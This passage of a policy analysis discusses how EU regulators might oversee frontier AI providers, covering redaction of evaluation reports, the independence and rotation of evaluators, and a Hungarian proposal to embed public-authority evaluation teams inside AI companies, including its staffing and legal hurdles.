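Redaction is another difficulty, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's evidence illustrate. The European Commission asks in its call on what grounds a provider should be allowed to redact or delay a report, and whether the report should state that something is missing and whether it affects the conclusions. It also asks how long evaluators should stay, who should grade them, and whether they should rotate or wait before taking a job with the company. Evaluators who share an office with the staff they are assessing may come to see things as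 the staff do.

Hungary has proposed placing EU teams inside the companies. The teams would work for a public authority, so they would not depend on the provider for their income or their next contract. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly keeps its own inspectors permanently at nuclear power plants. But placing two officials at each of 10 companies would take up 20 of the 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit, so the proposal would need new staff.

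An embedded team might also need a new legal basis, because the Act's articles on models do not provide for officials to work on a company's premises, though a provider could agree to host them. The Office would have its best chance of getting that agreement in a settlement after an incident, when the company has reason to offer commitments that the Commission can make binding. The Office could ask for an embedded team as one of those commitments, and would learn from the first case whether to extend the arrangement to other providers.
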